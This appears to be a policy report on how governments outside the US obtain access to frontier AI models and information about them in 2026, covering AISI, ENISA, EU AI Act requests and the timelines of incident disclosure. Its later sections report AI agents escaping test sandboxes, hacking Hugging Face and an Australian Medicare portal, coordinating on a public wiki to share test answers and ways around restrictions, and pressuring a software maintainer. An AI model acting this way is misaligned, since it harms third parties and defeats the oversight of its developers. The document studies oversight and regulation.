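Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. It gave access to 12 American technology companies and 40 other organisations, because it feared wider release could lead to large-scale cyberattacks. AISI tested the model that month. Politico spoke to officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe, and only Germany's said it was in talks with Anthropic about Mythos. The German agency had learned something about how the model worked but had not tested it, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*.

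The Decoder attributes this gap largely to expertise and relationships. AISI had a large technical team and could pay more than standard government rates, while slow hiring and rigid pay scales had held back the EU's AI Office. It was also unclear whether EU law applied to a model that Anthropic had not put on the European market. US export controls cannot explain the gap, because they came two months later.

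By May the European Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos without agreeing on access. OpenAI had offered the Commission its GPT-5.5 Cyber model. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* quotes Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier contrasting a company "proactively offering" access with one that had so far provided only "good exchanges". He would not say whether the Commission had formally asked Anthropic for Mythos.

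The difference seems to come partly from the companies' choices about whom to trust with a powerful model and on what terms. The danger of the models probably does not explain all of it, because AISI had found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model able to complete one of its simulated cyberattacks from start to finish.

Anthropic offered ENISA access in late May, but the two sides then argued for months about its type and scope, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). The export controls further complicated the talks. ENISA received Mythos 5 in September. Because it already had OpenAI's most advanced models, it could now compare the two companies' systems, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026). BDM places the testing under Article 55 of the AI Act, but the Commission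 credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic, which sounds more like a negotiated arrangement than the use of a legal power.

By then Anthropic had a newer model, Mythos 5.1, which it launched for approved partners on 1 September with improvements in cybersecurity and biology. AISI did not receive it, although similar American organisations did, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. This was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release testing. ENISA did not receive Mythos 5.1 either.

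| Model | First available | AISI | ENISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April 2026, to selected partners | Tested in April; newer version tested in May | No access as of May |
| Mythos 5 | June 2026, to selected partners | Testing by late July | Access announced in September |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026, to US organisations | No access in September | No access in September |

The obstacles to access changed over these months. Anthropic alone decided who got Mythos Preview. For Mythos 5, the EU faced both the company's terms and a US restriction. Anthropic gave AISI no explanation for withholding Mythos 5.1, though it said in its launch announcement that it was working with the US government to extend access to partners at home and abroad as soon as possible, according to enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*. An outside government needs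 to know who is restricting access, because a better offer to the company will not remove a US restriction.

### The White House request of September 2026

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose story ran in Business Standard. Two days before the report, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

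The US government's reason was to secure US systems before developers shared the models with partner countries. A senior official called this "our policy with every new frontier model", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

It is hard to tell whether the word "every" is accurate, because AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release a few weeks earlier, at about the time Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. The US may have finished its review of GPT-6 Astra first, or the policy may have been newer or less consistent than the official suggested.

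The British government played down the effect, saying that AISI continued to work closely with the US government and the developers, and that no country could tackle the risks alone. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, had already acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the institute did not have Mythos 5.1. He stressed that it still tested some of the most capable models before release, such as GPT-6 Astra.

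On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* presents this as a reversal by Washington. Narayan had lobbied for the reversal, and he said a recent summit with King Charles III had helped bring ministers and technology executives together.

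The announcement was narrower than that headline. Narayan did not list all the models, and ministers had never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely, according to The Indian Express. Gemini 4 Argon is weak evidence of a reversal because it is a Google model, and the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic.

The later tests of OpenAI's models are better evidence. AISI's December results covered both GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, with their cyber safeguards disabled. AISI therefore had deep access to the newer model, but because the results were published after its launch, they do not prove that AISI had it before customers did.

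AISI's access to Anthropic's models is less clear. By 26 October AISI had published work on Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 but no evaluation of Mythos 5.1. It does not publish everything it tests, so it may have received the model by then. But a foreign government that relies on AISI's publications would have had no British evidence about Mythos 5.1.

### Should the home government go first?

The best argument for an American head start is defensive. With a few weeks' early access to a model that finds software flaws, the US government can find and fix those in its own networks before an attacker can use the same model. Two British government pilots used frontier AI for this kind of search and identified more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities.

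But British defenders need that time as much as American defenders do. If the US uses its full 30 days and the developer releases the model on day 31, American defenders will have had a month and British defenders one day. The executive order's 30 days run only until the developer shares the model with other trusted partners, so the order allows the company to wait several more weeks before the public launch. Waiting, though, would delay its product while competitors release theirs.

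Other countries may still get some of the benefit of an American head start. If US testers find a flaw in widely used software and report it to the manufacturer, the fix protects users everywhere. The executive order also set up a clearinghouse to coordinate work on such flaws. American testing does much less to protect a hospital system or tax database that only Britain uses, because American testers have no reason to examine it.

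Another argument concerns leaks, because each new group of testers adds people and computers through which someone could steal access to a model or misuse it. When Politico asked how the Commission would protect the models it hoped to receive, Regnier gave no specifics. AISI's own testing went wrong in July, when agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer. Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, reports that models from both Anthropic and OpenAI were involved. The incident shows that a respected testing body can lose control of a test, although it was not a leak.

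These are good reasons to set security conditions for testers, but they do not explain why the US should go first. A foreign laboratory that is not secure enough to receive a model in the first week will still not be in the fifth, unless something changes. American agencies are also targets, and the Congressional Research Service warns that gathering sensitive model details in federal systems could attract malicious actors.

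The home government also loses when foreign testers get a model late. Britain's AISI has more money and staff for testing than its American counterpart, and companies have used its findings to strengthen their models. If AISI receives a model only after launch, customers may be able to exploit a weakness before the developer fixes it, and American users would be exposed too.

A short US head start with a fixed end seems defensible for models with exceptional cyber capabilities. For other models, joint testing would meet most of the American concerns and disadvantage allies less, and the American and British institutes have done it before. Joint testing would require the US to trust British security, but so would handing over the model a month later.

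### Telling delay from denial

The US official described a queue in which American testers go first and partners follow, so an outside government would eventually get the same model. For weeks, officials in London or Brussels may be unable to tell this delay from a denial, especially if nobody gives a date. The September request reportedly depended on an American review being completed and had no public deadline.

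How much a delay matters depends on what else the government can use in the meantime. When a model is on public sale, AISI can still open an account and test the safeguards, but it has lost the chance to have problems fixed before launch, and perhaps access to the version with safeguards off. Mythos 5.1 was available only to approved organisations, so a government that was left out had no version of it to test.

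A long delay can also have nearly the same effect as a denial. ENISA received Mythos 5 about three months after selected partners did, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026), and by then Mythos 5.1 had been out for nine days. The older model was still worth testing because many of its abilities and weaknesses probably carried over, but ENISA could not tell from Mythos 5 alone how much the new version had improved.

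In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks frontier models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the newest models three months later would complete tasks about 1.6 times as long. By May, AISI had found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well ahead of this trend. Open-weight models were only a few months behind the frontier on cyber tasks, so a government that waits three months for a closed model may have little time left to prepare before anyone can download a model with similar skills.

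## Using legal powers to obtain documents and answers

Anthropic had launched a newer version of Mythos 5 by the time ENISA negotiated access to it. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to use its powers under the AI Act instead of relying on negotiation. These powers cover any developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Britain has no comparable law, so the EU's first months of enforcement are the best available test of how much an outside government can learn by compelling developers to provide information.

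### What developers must write down

Article 53 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models, not only frontier ones. The developer must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request. It must also give information to companies that build products on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The public can read only the summary, which is more useful for copyright disputes than for judging how dangerous the model is.

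Article 55 adds duties for developers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable models, which could cause large-scale harm. Developers must evaluate these models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and the computers it runs on. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that EU rules cover more models, risks and kinds of harm than any American state law.

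These duties took effect in August 2025, a year before the powers to enforce them. According to EUbusiness, the AI Office was supposed to work closely with developers during that year. When Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, the Commission could remind Anthropic of the rules but not yet fine it.

Article 55 does not specify how a developer should record its work. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies sign voluntarily, provides much of that detail. Signatories prepare a Safety and Security Framework, which sets out how the company manages severe risks across its models, and a Model Report on each model. The European Commission lists both among the documents developers should submit to the AI Office through a secure platform, so the Office receives them without having to know what to ask for.

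The Code also covers external evaluation, whose legal status is less clear. The AI Act does not require third-party evaluation, as CSIS points out, but Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, called the use of outside experts an obligation under the Act in an interview reported in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). This uncertainty matters less for OpenAI and Anthropic, which have both signed the Code. A developer that has not signed could argue that its own tests are enough.

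### From questions to an evaluation

Article 91 lets the Commission request the documents that Articles 53 and 55 require, and any other information it needs to check compliance. Each request must give its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and warn of the fines for misleading answers, according to a law firm's guide on Mondaq. The Commission cannot ask for everything a company knows about AI risk, but this limit is loose in practice because most questions about testing or monitoring relate to a duty in Article 55.

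Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model if the developer's answers are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk. The office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer to gather more information before requesting access, according to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 92*.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the European Commission to request access to the model's source code, its weights, and the infrastructure that hosts it, along with the ability to inspect and change the model's state while it runs. The Commission can request every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also require the developer to switch off logging that would record the tests, so that the testers need not reveal which weaknesses worry them. As written, these powers allow deeper access than AISI is known to have obtained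 by agreement.

Finding people to use that access may be harder. The Commission can appoint outside experts, but it must consider whether they have had contracts with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. Evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research know frontier models well partly because they work with developers. The rule could count against some of the most experienced candidates, though it does not bar them automatically. The Commission can also appoint members of the AI Act's scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts, without an open call.

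The powers over models do not include searching a company's offices. Mondaq describes separate powers to inspect premises and interview people, but these cover AI systems, such as chatbots, that a developer builds on its own model. An inspection in San Francisco would still need American consent.

According to Mondaq, the maximum fine of 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, also applies to companies that ignore requests, give misleading answers or obstruct evaluations. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for refusing information or access. The higher maximum is probably right, because the lower figures match the penalty for a different offence, misleading authorities about an AI system. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, 3% would exceed €9 billion.

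### The first requests

The first requests had gone out by 26 August 2026, when *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had been sent them. The law firm's guide dates them to 29 August, probably because of a LinkedIn post that Virkkunen wrote that weekend, which AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) quotes.

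The EU has sent questions on safety to about 10 developers of the most advanced models, and questions on copyright and training data to about 20 companies, Virkkunen said in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. She confirmed that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies. The EU is therefore seeking answers from developers in the United States and China, the two countries that hold most of the evidence, and it can ask without either government's help.

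The safety questions covered how developers protect their models from theft by people or other AI systems, what access external evaluators receive, whether developers follow up on the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) adds that the Commission left out some developers because it was already in close dialogue with them. A company risks a fine if it misleads the Commission in reply to a formal request, but it may not face the same risk in an informal conversation, so the Commission could end up with weaker assurances from the companies it talks to most.

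The requests that Virkkunen described in October were almost certainly the August ones, since the topics match, although the news coverage made them look new. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked outside organisations. The same day, Virkkunen said in Dublin that the AI Office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) connects that speech with her remarks to the scientific panel on 9 October, when she described the first requests, which went to developers of the most advanced models.

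In Lisbon in November, Virkkunen said that the companies had answered the first requests and that the AI Office was analysing the replies. She added that on Friday 6 November the Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic a separate set of questions about the hacking incidents. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* also describes requests to the two companies about the incidents, including questions the panel had contributed since 9 October.

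Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who say the Commission approached both companies in October about the incidents. This may have been an informal approach before the Commission sent its formal questions, or Bloomberg's sources may have merged the two rounds.

In its November requests, the Commission asked about every case in which a model had broken out of containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment, safety and security. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

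Virkkunen said the second round was needed because the Commission still had no overall picture of the incidents after the first. The companies had reported incidents to it, but it had learned of some cases from the press. She said the companies were sometimes unaware of what their agents were doing. A legal request cannot make a company disclose an attack it has not noticed, but a question about "all instances" should prompt it to search its logs. Virkkunen also acknowledged incidents at other companies, but OpenAI and Anthropic are the only ones the Commission has said it asked about incidents.

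By early December both companies had replied, and the Commission was still assessing their answers, which it has not published. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings in December or January, but a spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information. The Commission has not announced any finding that either company broke the law.

### Does the Act reach models in testing?

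The incidents happened during the companies' own tests. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Critics of the Commission argue that the Act does not apply because the tests were internal, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*.

The critics have a good textual argument. In the Act, real-world testing means deliberately trying a system outside the laboratory to gather data about it. An agent that escapes from an exercise meant to be sealed does not easily fit that description.

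A Commission official accepted that the rules do not apply during testing, but said the Act begins to apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The official said this had happened with the attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. Punto Informatico expects this broad reading of the Act to lead to the first legal disputes between the Commission and the companies.

The Commission's reading avoids the strange result that a developer would have fewer duties for a model it failed to contain than for one it had tested and released. But it would also, just as strangely, make the law's coverage of a test depend on how the test ends. On the official's account, the duty to assess risk would begin only after a model escapes, although assessment is most useful before then.

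People familiar with the matter made a different argument to Bloomberg, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This seems easier to defend when the developer already has other models on the European market. The Commission is entitled to check how the company manages those models' risks, and a company that cannot keep an agent inside a test may have weaknesses that affect them too. The Commission could therefore justify asking about a test even if it could not fine the company for it.

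The dispute has not yet stopped the Commission from getting answers, since both companies replied. It would matter more if a company refused to answer and the Commission tried to punish it. If the critics then won in court, the EU could lose much of its power to investigate the period before a model's release. Apollo Research thinks some of the most severe loss-of-control risks may arise in that period.

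### Documents under California and New York law

Foreign governments can read the documents that American state laws require developers to publish, although these laws give them no right to request anything themselves. California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, both require developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The published versions are often redacted.

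Legislators in both states considered requiring outside evaluation but dropped the idea. Developers there need only disclose whether they used a third-party evaluator. Illinois's S.B. 315 does require outside evaluation, according to CSIS. Such evaluations could produce better evidence than a company's description of its own tests, but other governments would benefit only if they could see the results.

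The state laws also define catastrophe narrowly, with thresholds of roughly 50 to 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. If a model helped criminals shut down a regional hospital network for a week, the harm might fall below both thresholds. The EU's definition includes disruption of infrastructure and violations of rights. A foreign official reading an American risk summary should therefore check which harms it covers before relying on a low rating.

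The summaries of internal-use risks that large developers must send to Cal OES are more useful for assessing loss of control. However, Senate Bill 53 exempts them from public records requests, so a foreign government cannot obtain them that way.

The value of all these documents depends on how much detail officials require. The Carnegie report on Senate Bill 53, by Ziosi and others, treats the level of detail in safety frameworks as one of the main choices California still has to make. That choice will also affect what officials in other countries can read.

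| Document | Required by | Who can get more than the public | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | AI Act, Article 53 | AI Office and national authorities in the EU, on request | Nothing, unless the developer chooses to publish it |
| Summary of training content | AI Act, Article 53 | Nobody, as the summary is public | The whole summary |
| Safety and Security Framework | EU Code of Practice | AI Office | A redacted or summarised version |
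| Answers to requests for information | AI Act, Article 91 | European Commission | Nothing so far |
| Safety framework | Senate Bill 53; RAISE Act | The developer keeps the full version | A redacted or summarised version |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Senate Bill 53 | Cal OES | Nothing |

Unlike confidential documents, published ones give every government the same text to read and quote without anyone's permission. Officials can also save each version of a safety framework and ask the company why it removed a commitment. California's Senate Bill 53 forbids developers to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so foreign readers also benefit from the state's enforcement.

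A true document can still mislead by omission, however, as METR found when it compared the internal and public versions of Anthropic's risk report.

### When a company will not answer

If a developer ignores a request from the Commission, the Commission can open proceedings, send the company its preliminary findings and, after allowing at least 21 days for a written response, fine it. The Commission has five years from the offence to impose a fine. Each new request for information restarts that period, up to a normal maximum of ten years. Frontier models may be obsolete within months, so a case could outlast the model it concerns. A fine also does not itself give the Commission the missing document.

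Interim measures could be much faster. The Commission can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and prima facie evidence of an infringement. A refusal to answer might count as the infringement, but the Commission would also need evidence of urgent danger, which may be what the company is withholding.

Developers probably give incomplete or untrue answers more often than they openly refuse to answer. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups point out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, including claims about computing power and test results. Building that capacity seems at least as urgent as larger fines, given how small the AI Office's enforcement team is.

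The European Commission has some ways to check what developers tell it. It put safety questions to about 10 developers, so it can compare their replies and ask why one company lacks a precaution that the others have. It has also opened a secure channel for people who work with developers to report violations, and another for businesses that build on the developers' models. An employee who knows that a company's monitoring covers only half of its agents could tell the AI Office, even if it had not asked about monitoring.

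A developer could also respond by withdrawing its model from Europe. Withdrawing a popular product would be expensive, so a threat to do so may not be very credible. A developer would lose fewer European customers by withdrawing a model like Mythos Preview, which went only to selected partners. If the company kept selling other models in the EU, the Commission could still ask how it manages their risks, but would have a weaker legal claim to information about the withdrawn model.

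Withdrawing a model from the EU would not remove the danger either, and it would leave the EU with less evidence about the model. A criminal elsewhere could still use it against a European hospital, and an agent being tested in California could still break into a European server.

An order from the developer's home government would be harder to overcome. The US export controls of June 2026 showed that Washington can cut foreigners off from a model at short notice. A similar order could cover weights or technical documents, which the Commission can request under Article 92. The company would then have to break either American or European law, and it would probably obey the government that can prosecute its executives. The Commission could still fine the company, but it would not get the evidence and would risk a larger quarrel with President Trump. Bloomberg notes that Trump has accused the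 EU of using its technology laws to target American firms.

Reported American pressure on developers has so far concerned access to models, and OpenAI and Anthropic answered the Commission's written questions. An outside government may therefore find documents and answers easier to obtain than access to a model. The Commission can improve its chances by asking for facts that Washington has little reason to protect. For example, the number of European organisations an agent attacked is less sensitive than how it got in. American authorities may also be divided, since Virkkunen said several US states were investigating as well.

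Most outside governments have far less leverage than the EU. If a country with a small market copied Article 91, a developer might leave that market rather than answer. Such a government may do better to ask the developer for a copy of a document it has already written for regulators in the EU or California. This would take the company little extra work, and it is free to share its own documents unless its home government forbids it. But it would need to trust the recipient to keep them secret.

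## Tracing who was told about the AI agent incidents of 2026, and when

In November, the European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about AI agents that had left the companies' own tests and entered other people's systems. For four sets of incidents, enough dates are public to estimate how long each took to come to light, and sometimes to tell who heard first. A long delay can mean that the developer did not notice what its agents had done, or that it noticed and kept quiet. The difference matters for policy because a duty to report within three days of discovery does not help with an undiscovered breach.

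| | Hugging Face | Anthropic's evaluation runs | DseWiki | Medicare statistics portal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 11–13 July | April onwards, plus a case in January | 24 May to 2 July | 19 June |
| Developer noticed | 19 July | Late July; August for the January case | Unclear, possibly 22 June | By 12 August |
| First government told | Unclear | Unclear | Report to the European Commission, date unclear | Australia, 10 September |
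| Other governments told before publication | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Public disclosure | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | 30 July; September for the January case | 4 September, by outside researchers | 24 September, by Australia's prime minister |

Most of the gaps concern governments. There is no public sign that any government warned another about any of these incidents.

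### Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model, which it did not intend to release, could hack. The models had some safeguards turned off and no direct internet access. The agents escaped the test environment and searched for the solutions to the test, which they inferred might be on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical account of the incident.

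Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. Its security team stopped it, and on 16 July the company announced that an AI agent had compromised its systems. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate strange activity in their research systems, which they did not yet connect with Hugging Face. A day later they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident on 21 July.

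Hugging Face told the public about the break-in three days after it ended on 13 July. OpenAI received the alert that led it to the breach six days after the break-in ended, identified its own agents as the likely source after seven days, and said so publicly after eight. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This fairly describes what happened on OpenAI's network, but Hugging Face had already stopped the attack by the time the two teams spoke.

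Between 16 and 20 July, a government could have learned from Hugging Face's announcement that an AI agent had attacked a company, but not which developer to question. It would not have learned of the attack from OpenAI.

OpenAI had also missed earlier signs. In late May one of its teams saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet when the rules did not allow it. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and the staff on call said the test did not need to stop. On 5 July OpenAI discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of a shared internal service and took the service offline. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the public internet again the next day.

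The June alert came 14 days before the break-in began. OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals could have prompted an earlier response. According to Fortune (2026), its staff revealed the May activity at Black Hat, a security conference. The company published its technical account on 26 August, 36 days after its first announcement.

It is harder to establish what governments heard. When OpenAI describes its initial response, it mentions Hugging Face, outside security advisers and two nonprofit evaluators, but no government. It does not say there, or in its July announcement, what it told the European Commission before going public. The Commission learned of some incidents from the companies and of others from the press, so it could have heard about the Hugging Face incident either way.

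California said the breach did not meet its reporting threshold. Senate Bill 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, but the agents had stolen code and credentials. The state therefore received no report under the law that it could have passed on.

No government seems to have known about the danger before Hugging Face did, so none could have warned it. If OpenAI had reported the events of 5 July as a near miss, the report could have reached officials about five days before the break-in. Because it would have described a problem inside OpenAI, officials might not have guessed that Hugging Face was at risk. They would have been more likely to ask whether it was safe to restart the tests two days later.

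The agents also used accounts on other companies' services. On 28 July OpenAI counted four such accounts on four services in the Hugging Face incident, and a few more in other evaluations. It promised to notify the services' owners directly. In its technical report, it identifies one owner only as "Organization 1". If that organisation is in Canada or Japan, its government may know about the incident's effect on it only if the organisation chose to tell it.

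### Anthropic's evaluation runs

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic published the results on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement. It had found three incidents in which Claude got into the systems of a real organisation. These involved six runs in all, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler.

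Claude was doing hacking exercises in an environment run by Irregular, the security company that also tested GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that the environment should have had no internet connection, but someone had configured it wrongly.

The runs and the earliest incident dated back to April, according to Defense One (2026). At least 82 days therefore passed before OpenAI's announcement gave Anthropic a reason to look, and Anthropic told the public at most nine days later. Almost all of the delay came from Anthropic not having looked. Once it looked, it published faster than many companies would after an ordinary data breach.

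Anthropic's first search of the transcripts, done by an AI agent, missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff came across these runs in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. They then found the January attack by Claude Opus 4.6, as Anthropic recounts in its later assessment of all four incidents. The attack had gone unnoticed for at least six months. METR had not yet begun its review, so the prospect of an outside check was enough to improve the company's own search.

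Anthropic says it has notified the affected organisations. It is unclear which countries they are in, or whether Anthropic told any government before 30 July. A government that wanted to know whether Claude had attacked a company on its territory would have had to ask Anthropic, or hope that the attacked company had noticed and reported it. Another government could hardly have warned the victims in April, since Anthropic itself did not know about the attacks then.

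When Australia asked, at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, testified that the company had by then reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breaches of Australian government websites, according to The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks*. Australia got this useful evidence without help from Washington. But the evidence is only as reliable as the search, and Anthropic's first search had missed a breach in a much smaller set of transcripts.

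Britain knew about the July incident in AISI's own cyber tests before anyone else because its government was running them. It made the incident public on 4 August, within about five weeks at most. Both companies were slower to disclose most of their own cases, perhaps because AISI was watching a small number of tests and not millions of training runs.

### The German wiki

DseWiki is a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. By 2026 hardly anyone used it. Over several weeks that spring and summer, AI agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's used it as a message board to swap test answers and ideas for getting around the restrictions on them.

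The programmer and blogger Simon Willison has summarised the researchers' timeline. Agents made a few trial edits on a related site on 11 May and began posting links to DseWiki on 24 May. On 2 June a human moderator noticed the activity and started cleaning up. From 16 June the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week, and on 19 June they began saving backup copies because the moderator was deleting their pages. The activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a last burst on 1 and 2 July.

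Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 messages under 3,700 agent names. Reuters, which published the story first, reported more than 15,000 edits. The two figures may count different things. The reports also differ on whether the episode lasted six weeks or two months, depending on whether they start from the trial edits.

The DseWiki moderator noticed the agents' edits on 2 June, nine days after the first links appeared. *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*, from The Next Web, is therefore not quite right that nobody noticed until late August. But the moderator treated the edits as spam, and a volunteer on a nearly abandoned site had little reason to suspect a leading AI company. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd were among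 those who recognised what the edits were, as they searched the web for signs of unauthorised agents. Their findings became public on 4 September, 103 days after the agents arrived on DseWiki.

It is unclear when OpenAI learned of the edits. Willison presumes that they stopped on 22 June because OpenAI shut the agents down. If so, the company took 29 days to notice and then said nothing in public for another 74. But the test may have ended that day, and the agents' return on 1 July suggests that OpenAI had not fully dealt with the problem, if it knew of it. If OpenAI learned of the wiki only from the researchers, it failed to notice the problem for nearly all of the 103 days.

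An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and would not have belonged in a report on that incident, and that the company had disclosed relevant incidents. This explains why OpenAI left the wiki out of its Hugging Face report, but not why it published nothing about the wiki elsewhere before the researchers did.

OpenAI filed a report about the wiki with the European Commission, but the date is unclear. This could be the only one of the four cases in which a government body knew something that another government needed. If the report arrived before September, the Commission knew that an American company's agents had taken over a German site, and it could have told the German authorities, who could have told the moderator. If the report arrived after the story broke, the takeover was already public and no warning was needed.

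In the United States, the report also led Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly who campaigns for AI regulation, to ask whether OpenAI had deliberately stonewalled Congress while answering the EU, according to Fortune (2026). His question does not establish that it did, but a company's home government can know less than a foreign one if only the foreign government has a law that requires answers.

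The wiki lost little except its moderator's time. A warning about it in June, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, might have been more valuable to others, because it would have shown that OpenAI's agents were acting on the open web without permission. The wiki was probably not the only such site. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how volunteers kept finding more after the story appeared.

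### The Medicare portal

During the wiki's busiest week, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The Straits Times' *Australia PM Albanese says OpenAI agent breached government website in June* calls it the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government site. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal model without the usual safeguards, to find out how much the government spent per person on skin medicines in communities in the state of Victoria. When the agent had trouble getting the figures, it found a way into non-public parts of the service.

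This is the best documented of the four cases because the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages to parliament in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the sequence of events from them.

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the incident internally by this date | 54 |
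| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness, informs the Australian Signals Directorate and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it | 97 |

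Some news reports date the breach to 18 June, as Albanese did in the announcement covered by Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The 18 and 19 June dates probably refer to the same moment, because the agent entered the portal between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in California. The government's review might have settled the date, but *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the government published only the review's recommendations, not its findings.

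OpenAI found the breach while checking its older training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face incident. It then waited at least 29 days before telling Australia, and in that time published its technical account of the Hugging Face breach. It emailed Services Australia at an inbox meant for tips from the public about security flaws, and described the matter as a "security vulnerability". Staff, who check that inbox once a day, saw the email almost 36 hours later, on a Friday, and began to validate it on Monday.

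The Australian Signals Directorate, which handles the country's cyber defence, learned of the incident on 15 September, five days after the email, and the prime minister's office learned of it four days later. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*, Albanese said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and had notified the government in an unacceptable way. He had reason to complain, but his own government was responsible for nine days of the delay. Its staff rated the incident as low in impact, perhaps because the email read like an ordinary bug report.

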